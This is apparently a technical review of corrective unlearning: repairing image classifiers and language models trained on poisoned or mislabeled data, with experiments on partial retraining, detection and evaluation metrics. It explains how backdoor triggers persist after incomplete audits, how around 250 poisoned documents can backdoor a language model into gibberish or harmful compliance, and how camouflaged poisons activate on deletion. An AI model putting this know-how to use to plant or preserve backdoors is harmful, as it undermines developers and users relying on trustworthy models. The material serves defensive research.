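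When the developer finds all 500 bad images and retrains, the result is the clean reference model, which passes both tests. Retraining after an incomplete audit also passes the privacy standard, because that retraining is the standard's benchmark for other methods. But the resulting model calls nearly every patched photograph an airplane, and the 10% it gets right are the ones that do show airplanes. This failure shows up in corrected accuracy, but not in a membership attack or in accuracy on ordinary photographs.

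The developer who corrects the labels has taught the network to ignore the patch, so corrected accuracy is high. But the network has trained on the 400 images even more than before, and it is unusually confident about them, which a membership attack detects. This is a serious failure if the images are private, and otherwise harmless. Brief further training changes the network too little to pass either the corrected accuracy test or the membership attack.

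This mismatch occurred in experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues. Images poisoned with faint random noise had no significant effect on test accuracy, so even the original model would pass a test of repair, although the noise had left a measurable trace. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports a privacy failure that involved no bad data. Unlearned models recognized slightly altered copies of deleted images more often than retrained models did.

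In an apparent case of the opposite mismatch, Pawelczyk and colleagues report that methods which do well against membership inference still fail to remove the effects of poisoned data. But the researchers had identified all the poisoned records, so retraining without them would have removed the poison. The methods that left it in place therefore failed to match retraining as well as to repair the model, and the membership attacks didn't reveal that they differed from retraining.

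### Where the two standards agree and where they conflict

When α is 1, S_f and S_m are the same set, so retraining without the identified records produces the clean reference model. Both standards then have the same target, so the claim that repair needs a different "gold standard" no longer applies.

The privacy and repair standards still differ in what a method has to match. The privacy standard covers every feature of the model, including its accuracy on affected inputs, so a method that meets it closely will also repair the model about as well as retraining would. A method that repairs the model may not meet the privacy standard, because a repair only has to match two accuracies.

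A repaired model can also do better than a retrained one. In the label-swapping experiment, SCRUB's error on the two confused classes was 19%, against 24% for retraining. The results varied by several points between runs, so the advantage may be partly due to chance. A real advantage would be a success for repair, but under the privacy standard any consistent difference from retraining is a mismatch.

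When α is below 1, the conflict can be sharper than the four models suggest. Suppose that only 1% of models retrained without the identified images classify patched photographs well. A method that meets the privacy definition with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 can then produce such a model at most 1.2% of the time. So if partial retraining leaves the fault in place, any method that reliably fixes it must fail the privacy standard.

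How often that happens depends on how regular the bad data is. If the 500 bad images had random label errors instead of a trigger, retraining without the 400 identified ones would remove most of the harm, and the two standards would require nearly the same model.

The main reason to judge repair by a separate standard is that audits don't reliably find every bad record. If they did, repair would be an easier version of deletion for privacy, with fewer things to match.

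### The objection that the real problem is detection

One objection is that a developer who could use the 400 known bad images to find the other 100 could remove all 500 and retrain. On this view, corrective unlearning is a detection problem, and developers should work on better detectors.

The best evidence for the objection comes from *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024). Ameya Prabhu and Amartya Sanyal worked on both this paper and the 2024 paper with Goel. The method starts from one input that the attack causes the model to misclassify, such as a stop sign it mistakes for a speed-limit sign, and traces the error back to the training data, so it doesn't need any known bad training records.

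To do this, Li and colleagues use an influence function, which estimates how much each training record contributed to a prediction. For a training record z_i and a test input z_test, the score is

Infl(z_i, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_i)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss on that record changes with each parameter, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On their own, these scores identify poisoned records poorly. So the researchers alter the misclassified image, for example by blurring or rotating it, pair it with a random label, and calculate the scores again. The alteration breaks the link between the attack and the test image, so the scores of poisoned records drop, while those of clean records show no clear trend. The researchers repeat this with many alterations and flag the records whose scores fall past a threshold in nearly all of them.

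Li and colleagues hid 125 to 500 poisoned images in training sets of 50,000. They tried three attacks, including one that adds an imperceptible pattern and leaves every label correct. Removing the images their detection method flagged and retraining the model eliminated the poisoning. Their method gave better results than the five other detection methods they tested.

Goel and colleagues considered this objection in their 2024 paper. They point out that researchers have studied how to detect bad data for decades, and they assume that developers already use the available tools. They ask what to do with a trained model when those tools have found only some of the bad data.

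Their other reply, drawn from learning theory, is that if the manipulation is subtle, the known bad records may be too few to train a detector that finds the rest. In their main poisoning experiment on CIFAR-10, the developer has at most 500 known bad images, each with 3,072 numbers.

A detector that perfectly sorts 500 bad and 500 good images may have learned nothing that helps with the next image. A simple detector multiplies each of an image's 3,072 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and labels the image bad if the total exceeds a threshold. For almost any collection of up to 3,073 images, some choice of weights and threshold will separate "bad" from "good" perfectly, even if somebody assigned those labels by tossing a coin.

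The theoretical results that Goel and colleagues cite concern the worst case. A white patch that always appears in the same corner is easy to find, because a detector can ignore the rest of the picture. An audit also finds thousands of clean images, which help rule out false patterns. Goel and colleagues say only that detection "may well be impossible", and they list as an open question how to find more bad records from a known sample. Li and colleagues later showed that detection can work even for some attacks that people can't see.

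Still, Li and colleagues need at least one misclassified input to start from, and a developer may not have one until the attacker uses the backdoor. The developer must also repair the model after detecting the bad data. Retraining may cost too much, and cheaper methods often fail to remove poison even when the developer has identified all of it. Some of them also make the model much less accurate if the detector has flagged many clean images by mistake. A developer may be able to repair a model without finding all the bad records. In the benchmark by Goel and colleagues, one method disabled a trigger with a tenth of the bad images identified, although it made the model less accurate on other images.

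A developer also cannot know whether a detector has found all the bad data. If it flags 500 images, the training set may contain 600 bad ones. Better detection makes repair easier, but the developer still has to judge the repair by checking how the corrected model behaves on affected inputs.

### Data that is both private and wrong

Sometimes both standards apply to the same records. Suppose one clinic misunderstood the labeling instructions and attached the wrong diagnosis to 500 scans. The hospital that trained the model has identified 400 of them, and the patients in those 400 scans have asked it to erase their data. The hospital has to remove the influence of those patients' data and also stop the model from repeating the clinic's mistake.

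If retraining without the 400 scans leaves the mistake in place, no method can reliably match that retrained model and also fix the mistake. This conflict arises because the retrained model used for comparison has had no further processing. The hospital could retrain without the 400 scans and then repair the new model using only data that no one has asked it to erase. A repair that doesn't use a scan can't add new traces of it to the model. A definition of deletion that allows the same processing of the model used for comparison, as those of Sekhari and colleagues and Golatkar and colleagues do in different ways, could accept this as a proper deletion.

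The practical difficulty is that the hospital needs examples of the fault to repair it, and the patients have asked it to erase the best examples it has. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* deals with part of this problem. Most unlearning methods require the developer to keep the deleted records until the method has run, which can take months if requests are handled in batches. The paper's method, RELOAD, instead uses a gradient saved at the end of training. The loss is a sum over records, so subtracting the retained data's gradient leaves the gradient of the deleted records:

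∇L(deleted) = ∇L(all data) − ∇L(retained data)

The developer can therefore erase the records immediately. The saved gradient still contains some information about them, but the paper argues that reconstructing recognizable images from it would be difficult.

The researchers tested RELOAD separately for privacy and for repair. For privacy, they measured its accuracy on the deleted records and the success of a membership attack, then compared both with the results for a retrained model. For repair, they gave it corrupted data and report that it worked with only 10% of the bad records identified. They did not test it on records that were both private and wrong.

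The hospital could also make new examples of the fault by taking scans from patients who have given permission and mislabeling them the way the clinic did. Mozafari and colleagues train a copy of the faulty model on such examples, which makes the fault worse, and then subtract a multiple of the resulting parameter change from the original model. The hospital would have to understand the clinic's mistake well enough to imitate it.

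## Why retraining without the identified records can leave the fault in place

Suppose the developer in the running example deletes the 400 bad images the audit found and trains a new model from scratch on the other 49,600. The deleted images can't influence the new model, but 100 of the remaining images still carry the white patch and the label "airplane", and the model can learn the backdoor from those.

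### What the new model learns from the last 100 images

Goel and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 model for 4,000 steps with 512 images per batch, so it goes through the 49,600 images about 41 times. Each batch contains about one patched image on average. By the end, the model has been trained on patched images labeled "airplane" about 4,100 times.

If the attacker picked the images at random, about 10 of the 100 actually show airplanes. The other 90 show trucks, frogs and so on. As the model learns what trucks and frogs look like, its answers on these 90 start to disagree with their labels, and the loss on them is high. The model could lower that loss by memorizing 90 separate exceptions, or by learning a single rule that fits all 100 images: a white patch in the corner means "airplane". The rule barely raises the loss on clean training images, because hardly any of them have such a patch.

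All 500 patched images had the label "airplane", and so do the 100 that remain after the 400 are deleted. The patch therefore predicts the label as reliably as before, though the model has fewer examples to learn the pattern from. Schoepf and colleagues remark that a trigger is, informally, no different from the other concepts a network learns, such as what a stop sign looks like.

### Why the outcome depends on the type of corruption

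With swapped labels, the training data also contains evidence against the mistake. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats and 5,000 of dogs. In the interclass confusion experiment, half of each carry the other class's label. If the developer finds and removes a fraction α of the mislabeled images, the share of the remaining cats and dogs with the wrong label is

(1 − α) / (2 − α)

because for every 2,500 correct labels there are 2,500 × (1 − α) wrong ones. The table compares this with the trigger.

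| Identified fraction α | Patched images left, of 500 | Share of these labeled "airplane" | Mislabeled cats and dogs left, of 5,000 | Share of remaining cats and dogs with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100% | 5,000 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 100% | 2,500 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100% | 1,000 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 100% | 500 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | none left | 0 | 0% |

Each mislabeled cat picture the developer removes raises the share of cat pictures with the correct label. An ideal learner would need only a clear majority of correct labels to tell the classes apart. Real networks also fit many of the wrong labels, which affects their answers on similar pictures, so the confusion should fade gradually as α rises.

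Random label errors have a different effect. Schoepf and Foster explain that once a mislabeled image no longer influences the model, the model treats it like a new picture and usually classifies it correctly, using what it learned from other images of that class. Suppose the 500 bad images had random errors and the clean reference model is right about 90% of the time. After retraining without 400 of them, the new model should classify about 360 of those 400 correctly. If it memorizes the wrong labels of the other 100, as it may well do, it would be right on about 72% of the 500 images. The 100 remaining errors, 0.2% of the data, would hardly affect its answers on new pictures.

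Schoepf and colleagues attribute these differences to regularity, since a model can learn a shared pattern from only a few records. They support this by comparing each model's accuracy on the corrupted training images with its accuracy on corrupted test images. For the trigger, the two accuracies rose together almost linearly, so a model that had unlearned the patch on its training images had also unlearned it on new ones. For random label errors, there was little connection between the two.

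They also trained smaller networks, which have less room to memorize individual images. These learned fewer of the random errors and swapped labels, but they learned the trigger just as well, evidently because a single rule takes up very little of a network's capacity.

### The experiment by Goel and colleagues

Goel and colleagues tested these predictions with partial retraining, meaning training from scratch without the identified set. They used three collections of images.

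| Data set | Contents | Network | Images with the trigger | Images with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | ResNet-9 | 1% | 10%, cats and dogs |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | WideResNet-28x10 | 1% | 1%, maples and oaks |
| PCam | Scans of lymph node tissue, with or without cancer | WideResNet-28x10 | 1% | Not tested |

ResNet-9 is a small image network, and WideResNet-28x10 is a much larger one. For each combination, the researchers tested ten values for the fraction of bad records identified, from 10% to 100%, with three random seeds, and measured corrected accuracy on new test images.

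On the two sets of photographs, partial retraining did not make the model more resistant to the trigger when the developer had identified less than 80% of the poisoned images. The researchers say that even identifying 80% was not enough to remove the effects. The running example matches the 80% case on CIFAR-10, where 100 of the 500 poisoned images remain. When the developer had identified every poisoned image, partial retraining did better than any other method the researchers tried.

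Partial retraining worked steadily better against swapped labels as a larger fraction of the mislabeled images was identified. The difference between the two corruptions is roughly what we would expect from their regularity, but the experiment doesn't isolate regularity as the cause, because the corruptions also differ in how many images they affect and in whether the attacker alters the images.

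On PCam, as on the photographs, partial retraining did poorly until the developer had found most of the poisoned scans. The researchers labeled every patched scan as class zero, which in PCam means no cancer, so a backdoored model could miss a tumor in any scan with the patch.

This failure did not show in accuracy on images without the patch. Averaged over all identified fractions, partial retraining raised that accuracy by 0.75 percentage points from 90.5% on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data, and by 0.23 points on CIFAR-100. Retraining took 50 minutes on average, longer than any other method compared.

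Goel and colleagues repeated the poisoning with 0.2% and 2% of the images and reported similar trends. When they swapped the fewest labels, they saw no clear effect on new images, but the models still gave wrong answers on training images from the two classes. A few swapped labels seem to behave much like random errors, and a developer who tests only on new images will miss the damage.

The experiment covers only one trigger design. It also uses only three seeds, though that matters less for a method that shows no improvement at seven successive fractions on two data sets.

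### Averages from later experiments

Schoepf and Foster repeated the poisoning experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images and the same ten identified fractions. They measured accuracy on patched test images as a percentage of a clean reference model's accuracy, and called this the share of poison "healed". The original poisoned models scored 18.24%. Partial retraining averaged 40.68% across all these settings, with a standard deviation of 32 points.

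The average combines successes with near-total failures. Retraining healed 99.99% when the developer had identified all the poisoned images, but only 19.49%, hardly better than doing nothing, when the developer had identified just one.

The average also suggests that 80% is not a fixed threshold. If retraining had no effect when the identified fraction was 0.8 or below, and removed the fault completely at 0.9 and 1, the average would be about 35%. The actual average is higher, so retraining must have helped at 0.8 or below in some settings. These are most likely the settings with only 100 poisoned images, where identifying 80% leaves just 20 in the training data.

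Schoepf and Foster also tried other triggers on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of it. They took a pretrained vision transformer and trained it further on poisoned data. The table gives the share of poison healed, averaged over the same numbers of poisoned images and the same ten fractions. The last column gives the recovery rate, calculated from the other two.

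| Data set | Trigger | Original model | After partial retraining | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | White patch | 18.2% | 40.7% | 27% |
| Imagenette | White patch | 12.6% | 25.8% | 15% |
| Imagenette | Faint waves over the whole picture | 14.3% | 26.2% | 14% |
| Imagenette | Patch in a random corner | 56.3% | 65.4% | 21% |
| ImageNet | White patch | 11.0% | 39.8% | 32% |
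| ImageNet | Faint waves over the whole picture | 43.9% | 65.1% | 38% |
| ImageNet | Patch in a random corner | 53.8% | 70.6% | 36% |

These averages overstate how well partial retraining works, because a tenth of each one comes from the case where the developer has found all the bad data and the score is 100% by definition. Without that case, the average for the white patch on Imagenette falls from 25.8% to about 18%, compared with 12.6% for the original model. The high scores for the patch in a random corner mostly reflect a weak attack, since the original models already classified more than half of those pictures correctly.

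Schoepf and colleagues report a higher average for partial retraining, 53.61%, but their figure measures something different. It covers random label errors and interclass confusion as well as the trigger. The tests used 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with the identified fraction set at ten levels, and a ResNet-9 cut to half its usual capacity. They also measured plain accuracy on the corrupted training images, using the true labels, and the original models scored 35.33%.

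With a full-sized network, the original models scored 15.24% and partial retraining scored 44.13%. The larger network memorized more of the wrong labels, so there was more to repair, and the retrained network could also memorize more of the bad images left in the data. A developer can't use either average to predict how a particular repair will turn out, because the result depends heavily on the type of corruption and how many bad records remain.

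### Whether the number or the share of bad records matters

In the CIFAR experiments the training set is always about the same size, so the number of poisoned images and their share of the data rise and fall together. Whether the fault depends on the number or the share matters to a developer with a very large data set, because if it depends on the share, a hundred leftover records among a billion should be harmless.

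The best evidence comes from language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried other amounts of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained 72 models in all.

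The documents were designed to make a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the phrase. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and they counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, so a twentyfold difference in share had little effect.

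Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters on data with between 0.1% and 5% poisoned examples. How well the backdoor worked depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The model needed more of them to learn the backdoor when they were packed densely into the same batches. The researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of separate training steps that include poisoned examples.

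The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a language model into an assistant. In these experiments, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. When the researchers increased the clean data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same result.

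Souly and colleagues did not remove any poison and retrain, so applying their finding to incomplete removal is an inference. It is a fairly short one. A model retrained without the identified documents is in the same position as a model whose attacker planted only the remaining ones. If the attacker planted N documents and the developer finds a fraction α, then (1 − α)N remain. To get down to 100, the number that failed in the pretraining experiment, the developer needs

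α ≥ 1 − 100/N

That means finding 80% of 500 documents, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000. The formula doesn't include the size of the rest of the training set, so on this reasoning a developer can't rely on clean data to dilute the documents the audit missed.

On CIFAR-10, 100 leftover patched images were still enough to keep the backdoor working, but that number applies only to this attack. Removing 400 of 500 bad records, an identified fraction of 0.8, could therefore stop one attack but not another.

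The image experiments also give some support to this reasoning. Schoepf and Foster used the same numbers of poisoned images in Imagenette and in ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Their original models scored 13% and 11% on pictures with the white patch, so ImageNet's additional clean data did not protect the model. But partial retraining closed more of the gap on ImageNet, so the amount of clean data may make some difference when few poisoned images remain.

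Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple backdoors, and did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean data alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. A developer might therefore be able to repair a language model without finding every poisoned document, provided the extra training data is clean.

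### How an exact deletion can release an attack

Partial retraining can produce a fault that the original model didn't have, as well as leave an existing one in place. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes a "camouflaged" attack that depends on the developer honoring a deletion request.

The attacker contributes two small groups of images to the training data. The first group, on its own, would make the model misclassify a picture the attacker has chosen. The second group, the camouflage, cancels that effect. To a person, all the images look ordinary and correctly labeled. A model trained on both classifies the chosen picture correctly and has normal accuracy on other pictures, so the developer has no misbehavior to investigate.

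Later the attacker asks the developer to delete the camouflage images. The developer retrains from scratch without them, and the new model misclassifies the chosen picture. Di and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this against a social media platform's image filter, timing the request so that the filter lets through a damaging picture of a politician just before an election.

The attack worked on CIFAR-10, Imagenette and another subset of ImageNet, including when the developer used an approximate unlearning method instead of retraining. The researchers expect it to work with any effective unlearning method, because such methods are meant to produce the model that retraining would produce. The deletion is perfect by the privacy standard, because the reference model has the same fault.

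Di and colleagues studied deletion requests, not audits, but a similar problem could arise in a repair if an audit found more of the camouflage than of the images it was hiding. Removing more of the manipulated set would then make the model worse. A random audit makes this less likely because it should find both groups at about the same rate. A tip-off about one data source, however, could easily expose only one group.

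The attack is demanding because, in its basic form, the attacker needs to know the model's design and be able to calculate how training images affect it. Di and colleagues mention that other researchers have since found defenses against the technique used to make the poisoned images, but argue that the underlying risk remains because an attacker could combine camouflage with a different technique.

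### When retraining works

Retraining works well when the developer has found nearly all the bad data. Delta-Influence, a detection method by Li and colleagues, can often find that much from one misclassified input. They tested it with a ResNet-18 on three attacks: a white patch, a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, and "Witches' Brew", which leaves the labels correct and is designed to make the model misclassify one particular test picture.

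| Data set | Attack | Poisoned images | Share of these found | Share of flagged images that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | White patch | 500 | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faint pattern | 500 | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Witches' Brew | 500 | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | White patch | 350 | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Faint pattern | 125 | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Witches' Brew | 125 | 62.4% | 2.1% |

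After retraining without the flagged images, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases. The best competing detection methods achieved this in three. For the white patch on CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence missed only about five of the 500 poisoned images, and those were too few to bring the backdoor back. Together with the experiment by Goel and colleagues, this suggests that a CIFAR-10 model needs somewhere between about five and 100 patched images to learn the backdoor, although the two teams used different networks.

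In the same case, the method flagged about 2,800 images, of which 496 were poisoned, so the developer threw away some 2,300 good images, nearly 5% of the training set. Removing good images by mistake does little harm in retraining, and Li and colleagues report almost no loss of test accuracy. The loss could be more serious if the wrongly flagged images came mainly from a small class or a minority group.

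The fraction of bad records identified can be a poor guide to whether retraining will work. In tests of the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence found only 97 of the 500 poisoned images, yet retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to zero. When the researchers instead removed the other 403 poisoned images and left the 97 in, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisoned images in this attack do any real harm.

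The comparison is not quite even, because the flagged set also contained about 2,800 harmless images and the other set contained none. Still, the failure after removing four-fifths of the poison is striking, and it means that results from randomly chosen identified sets may be a poor guide to a detector that picks out the most harmful records. The situation is reversed for the faint pattern, where Li and colleagues report that a developer has to remove nearly all the poisoned images to stop the attack. They recommend it as a harder test for corrective unlearning than the white patch.

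The method is less dependable if the developer starts from a known bad training image, which is what an audit would usually provide. When Li and colleagues tried this with Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, they found only 8.4% of the poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. On CIFAR-100 they found 84%, and retraining stopped the attack.

Giving the method more misclassified images mainly reduces the number of clean images it wrongly flags. On Imagenette with the white patch, it found all the poisoned images from a single misclassified image, and 49% of the images it flagged were poisoned. That share rose to 66.7% with five misclassified images and 67.2% with ten. Test accuracy after retraining stayed at about 80% throughout, so a developer who has found one clear example of the fault may gain little by waiting for more.

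## Measuring the model's behavior: corrected accuracy, attack success rate and clean accuracy

In the retraining experiments, Goel and colleagues counted how often a model assigned patched pictures to their true class, while the tests of Delta-Influence counted how often the attack still worked. Removal can look successful by the second measure but not the first, because a model that no longer gives the attacker's answer may still give a wrong one.

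Most papers on repair report at least one of three measures. The table assumes a task with ten equally common classes and a clean reference model that classifies 90% of pictures correctly.

| Measure | Pictures tested | Answer counted | Clean reference model | Model that guesses at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected accuracy | Affected pictures, such as those with the trigger | The true class | 90% | 10% |
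| Attack success rate (ASR) | Pictures with the trigger whose true class is not the attacker's | The attacker's class | About 1% | 10% |
| Clean accuracy | Ordinary test pictures | The true class | 90% | 10% |

The clean reference model's ASR is slightly above zero because it misclassifies a tenth of the pictures and, by chance, puts about one in nine of those in the attacker's class.

### An example with 900 triggered pictures

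Suppose a developer takes 1,000 test pictures, 100 from each of ten classes, and adds the white patch to all of them. The attacker's class is "airplane". The developer sets aside the 100 pictures that really show airplanes, which leaves 900 for which the attacker's answer is wrong. Here is how four models might classify them:

| Model | "Airplane" | True class | Another wrong class | ASR | Corrected accuracy |
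|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 891 | 8 | 1 | 99% | 1% |
| Guesses at random | 90 | 90 | 720 | 10% | 10% |
| Always answers "frog" | 0 | 100 | 800 | 0% | 11% |
| Repaired | 10 | 810 | 80 | 1% | 90% |

Each picture gets exactly one answer, so for these 900 pictures

ASR + corrected accuracy + share of other wrong answers = 1

A corrected accuracy of 90% therefore guarantees that ASR is at most 10%, but if ASR is 10%, corrected accuracy could be anywhere between 0% and 90%.

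A fall in ASR shows that the trigger has stopped working, but the model may still give wrong answers. If an unlearning method turns the poisoned model into the one that guesses, ASR falls from 99% to 10%, yet the model still gets 810 of the 900 pictures wrong. The model that always answers "frog" is useless, even though it has the lowest ASR of the four.

Bad Teacher, one of the unlearning methods that aim only at forgetting, trains the model to imitate a randomly initialized network on the identified images. Goel and colleagues found that it did poorly on corrected accuracy for both the trigger and swapped labels. They attribute this to the conflict between randomizing the model's answers and correcting them. On the poisoned CIFAR-10 data, though, Bad Teacher raised accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.29 percentage points.

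Papers also differ on whether to exclude test images that truly belong to the attacker's class when computing ASR. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) include them in *MUBox*, a benchmark of 23 unlearning methods. They put a small patch on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and labeled them all class zero. When they retrained without those images, ASR was still around 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to class zero and the model classified them correctly.

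Putting the 100 patched airplanes back into the example has the same effect. The repaired model correctly classifies about 90 of them as airplanes, so its ASR rises from 1% to 10%, the same as for the model that guesses. The poisoned model gets all 100 right, so its corrected accuracy rises from 1% to 11%, about the same as for guessing. With these pictures included, ASR doesn't distinguish a repaired model from a random one, and corrected accuracy barely distinguishes a random one from a poisoned one, so a developer needs both figures. An ASR close to zero also becomes a bad sign, since it means the model is misclassifying patched airplanes.

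The same ambiguity affects one result from Schoepf and colleagues. As they repaired a backdoored model with half the bad images identified, the share of poisoned images it gave the attacker's label fell from 99% to about 10%, which they describe as random chance. But if about a tenth of those images truly belonged to the attacker's class, a fully repaired model would also give about 10% of them that label. Telling random guessing from full repair requires the accuracy on the true labels, which they report separately.

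### When there are only two classes

With two classes, a model that stops predicting the wrong class must predict the right one. So for pictures whose true class isn't the attacker's target, corrected accuracy equals 1 − attack success rate (ASR).

For example, if the attack works on 5% of PCam's patched tissue scans that show cancer, the model detects the cancer in the other 95%.

SCRUB did poorly against the trigger on photographs but much better on PCam, even when the developer had identified only a smaller part of the poison. Pushing the model away from "airplane" leaves nine possible answers on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, while pushing it away from a label on PCam leaves only one. Goel and colleagues expected this to be the only difference between their results on PCam and on photographs, and it was.

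Bad Teacher, however, kept doing poorly on PCam until the developer had found most of the poisoned scans. A model that gives random answers to patched scans has an ASR of 50% and misses half the cancers. So even with two classes, a method has to make the model favor the correct answer rather than guess. Good results on a two-class task are also weak evidence that a method will work with more classes, because ruling out the wrong answer in a two-class task leaves only the correct one.

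### Low attack success in a ruined model

Mozafari and colleagues report examples of broken models with a low ASR. They trained a large pretrained image model on data in which 2%, 10% or 20% of the images carried a white patch, then tried to remove the backdoor with Potion, a method from Schoepf and Foster. They measured ASR on the poisoned training images and clean accuracy on ordinary test images.

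| Share of training images poisoned | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9% | 98.4% | 1.0% | 87.8% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% | 0.7% | 73.5% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 10.4% | 1.2% | 49.4% |

After Potion was applied, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about chance when 10% or 20% of the images were poisoned. Judged by ASR alone, however, Potion succeeded all six times, and its best CIFAR-10 result was against the heaviest poisoning. Guessing evenly among the ten classes would give an ASR of about 10%, so the ruined models were probably assigning almost every picture to one of a few classes other than the attacker's, much like the model that always outputs "frog".

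A low ASR means even less on CIFAR-100, because a model that guesses at random among 100 classes gives the attacker's answer only 1% of the time. Potion's ASR was about the same at all three levels of poisoning.

This is a harsher test than Potion's designers had in mind. Schoepf and Foster poisoned at most 2% of the training images, and in their experiments the method did little damage. Mozafari and colleagues also gave Potion new images with the patch added instead of known bad training images. Potion keeps altering parameters until the model stops giving the attacker's label to the bad images Potion was given, and a model that has broken down will also meet that condition.

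A collapse can also push ASR up. In the backdoor test in *MUBox*, the L-CODEC method left a model that put nearly every picture in class zero, the attacker's class. Li and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 10% and an ASR of nearly 100%. Potion's clean accuracy at 10% poisoning was almost the same, but its ASR was 0.5%. Once a model has collapsed, its ASR depends on which class it collapsed into, so it doesn't show whether the method found the backdoor.

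### High clean accuracy in a backdoored model

A backdoor can work without lowering clean accuracy, as Gu and colleagues showed with a digit classifier. When Mozafari and colleagues compared their method with others on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, one of the other methods left a model with 97.9% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate.

Accuracy on unpatched pictures also can't show whether an audit has found enough of the bad data. Goel and colleagues found that retain accuracy, which excludes the affected pictures, hardly depended on the fraction of bad data identified. They therefore average it over all ten fractions for each method, but plot corrected accuracy separately for each fraction.

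Many papers report attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy together, to show both whether the backdoor still works and whether the model has collapsed. Li and colleagues count the removal of a backdoor as successful if the model keeps its clean accuracy and its ASR falls significantly. By that standard, they could reject L-CODEC because it didn't preserve clean accuracy, and another method, FCS, because its ASR was still 35%.

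Clean accuracy and ASR together can still miss a failure. Suppose a model classifies 90% of ordinary pictures correctly but calls every patched picture a frog, which is not the attacker's target class. It passes with a clean accuracy of 90% and an ASR of 0%, although its corrected accuracy is only about 10%. This may be uncommon. If a method only weakens the model's response to the patch, the rest of the picture will probably determine the answer again. A method that trains on patched images with random or deliberately wrong labels is more likely to replace one bad response with another. Testing patched pictures against their true labels would show whether this has happened.

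Clean accuracy is a better measure of repair when the bad data affects every class. Mozafari and colleagues gave a share of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels and trained the same kind of pretrained model on them:

| Share of labels replaced | Clean accuracy | Clean reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| 40% | 76.2% | 98.5% |
| 80% | 22.7% | 98.0% |

The damage from wrong labels is easy to see on an ordinary test set, and the team uses clean accuracy to measure how well it has been repaired.

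Swapped labels fall in between. If accuracy on cats and dogs drops from 80% to 50%, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops by only six percentage points, because those are two of its ten classes. The same drop on two of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 would lower clean accuracy by 0.6 points, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. Retain accuracy needn't fall at all, since it leaves out the two affected classes. For a trigger, clean accuracy and retain accuracy are the same, because an ordinary test set contains no affected pictures.

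### Targeted error and plain error

For swapped labels, the closest equivalent of ASR is targeted error, which Goel and colleagues defined in 2022 as the share of pictures from the two swapped classes that the model assigns to the other class of the pair. Kurmanji and colleagues' Fgt-Err is the number of such pictures instead of the share. Plain error includes every wrong answer, so on new pictures of the two classes it equals 1 minus corrected accuracy. In a ten-class task, a model that guesses at random has a targeted error of 10% and a plain error of 90%.

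Targeted error has the same weakness as ASR. A model that classifies every cat and dog as a frog never confuses cats with dogs, so its targeted error is zero even though its plain error on those images is 100%.

An experiment in the 2022 paper shows how much this can matter. Goel and colleagues tested several methods for deleting one class from a model trained on five CIFAR-10 classes. Targeted error here is the share of test pictures from the deleted class that the model still assigns to that class.

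| Model | Targeted error | Error on the full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.3% | 16.3% |
| Amnesiac Unlearning | 21.6% | 74.3% |
| L-CODEC | 20.2% | 80.3% |
| Last layer retrained | 4.3% | 31.9% |
| Fully retrained | 0.0% | 32.5% |

Amnesiac Unlearning and L-CODEC mostly just wrecked the model. They appear to have removed about four-fifths of the class, but so would a model that guesses among five classes, which has a targeted error of 20% and a test error of 80%. Amnesiac Unlearning undoes the parameter updates from every training batch that contained a deleted image, and because a whole class had to be deleted, it undid the updates from every batch.

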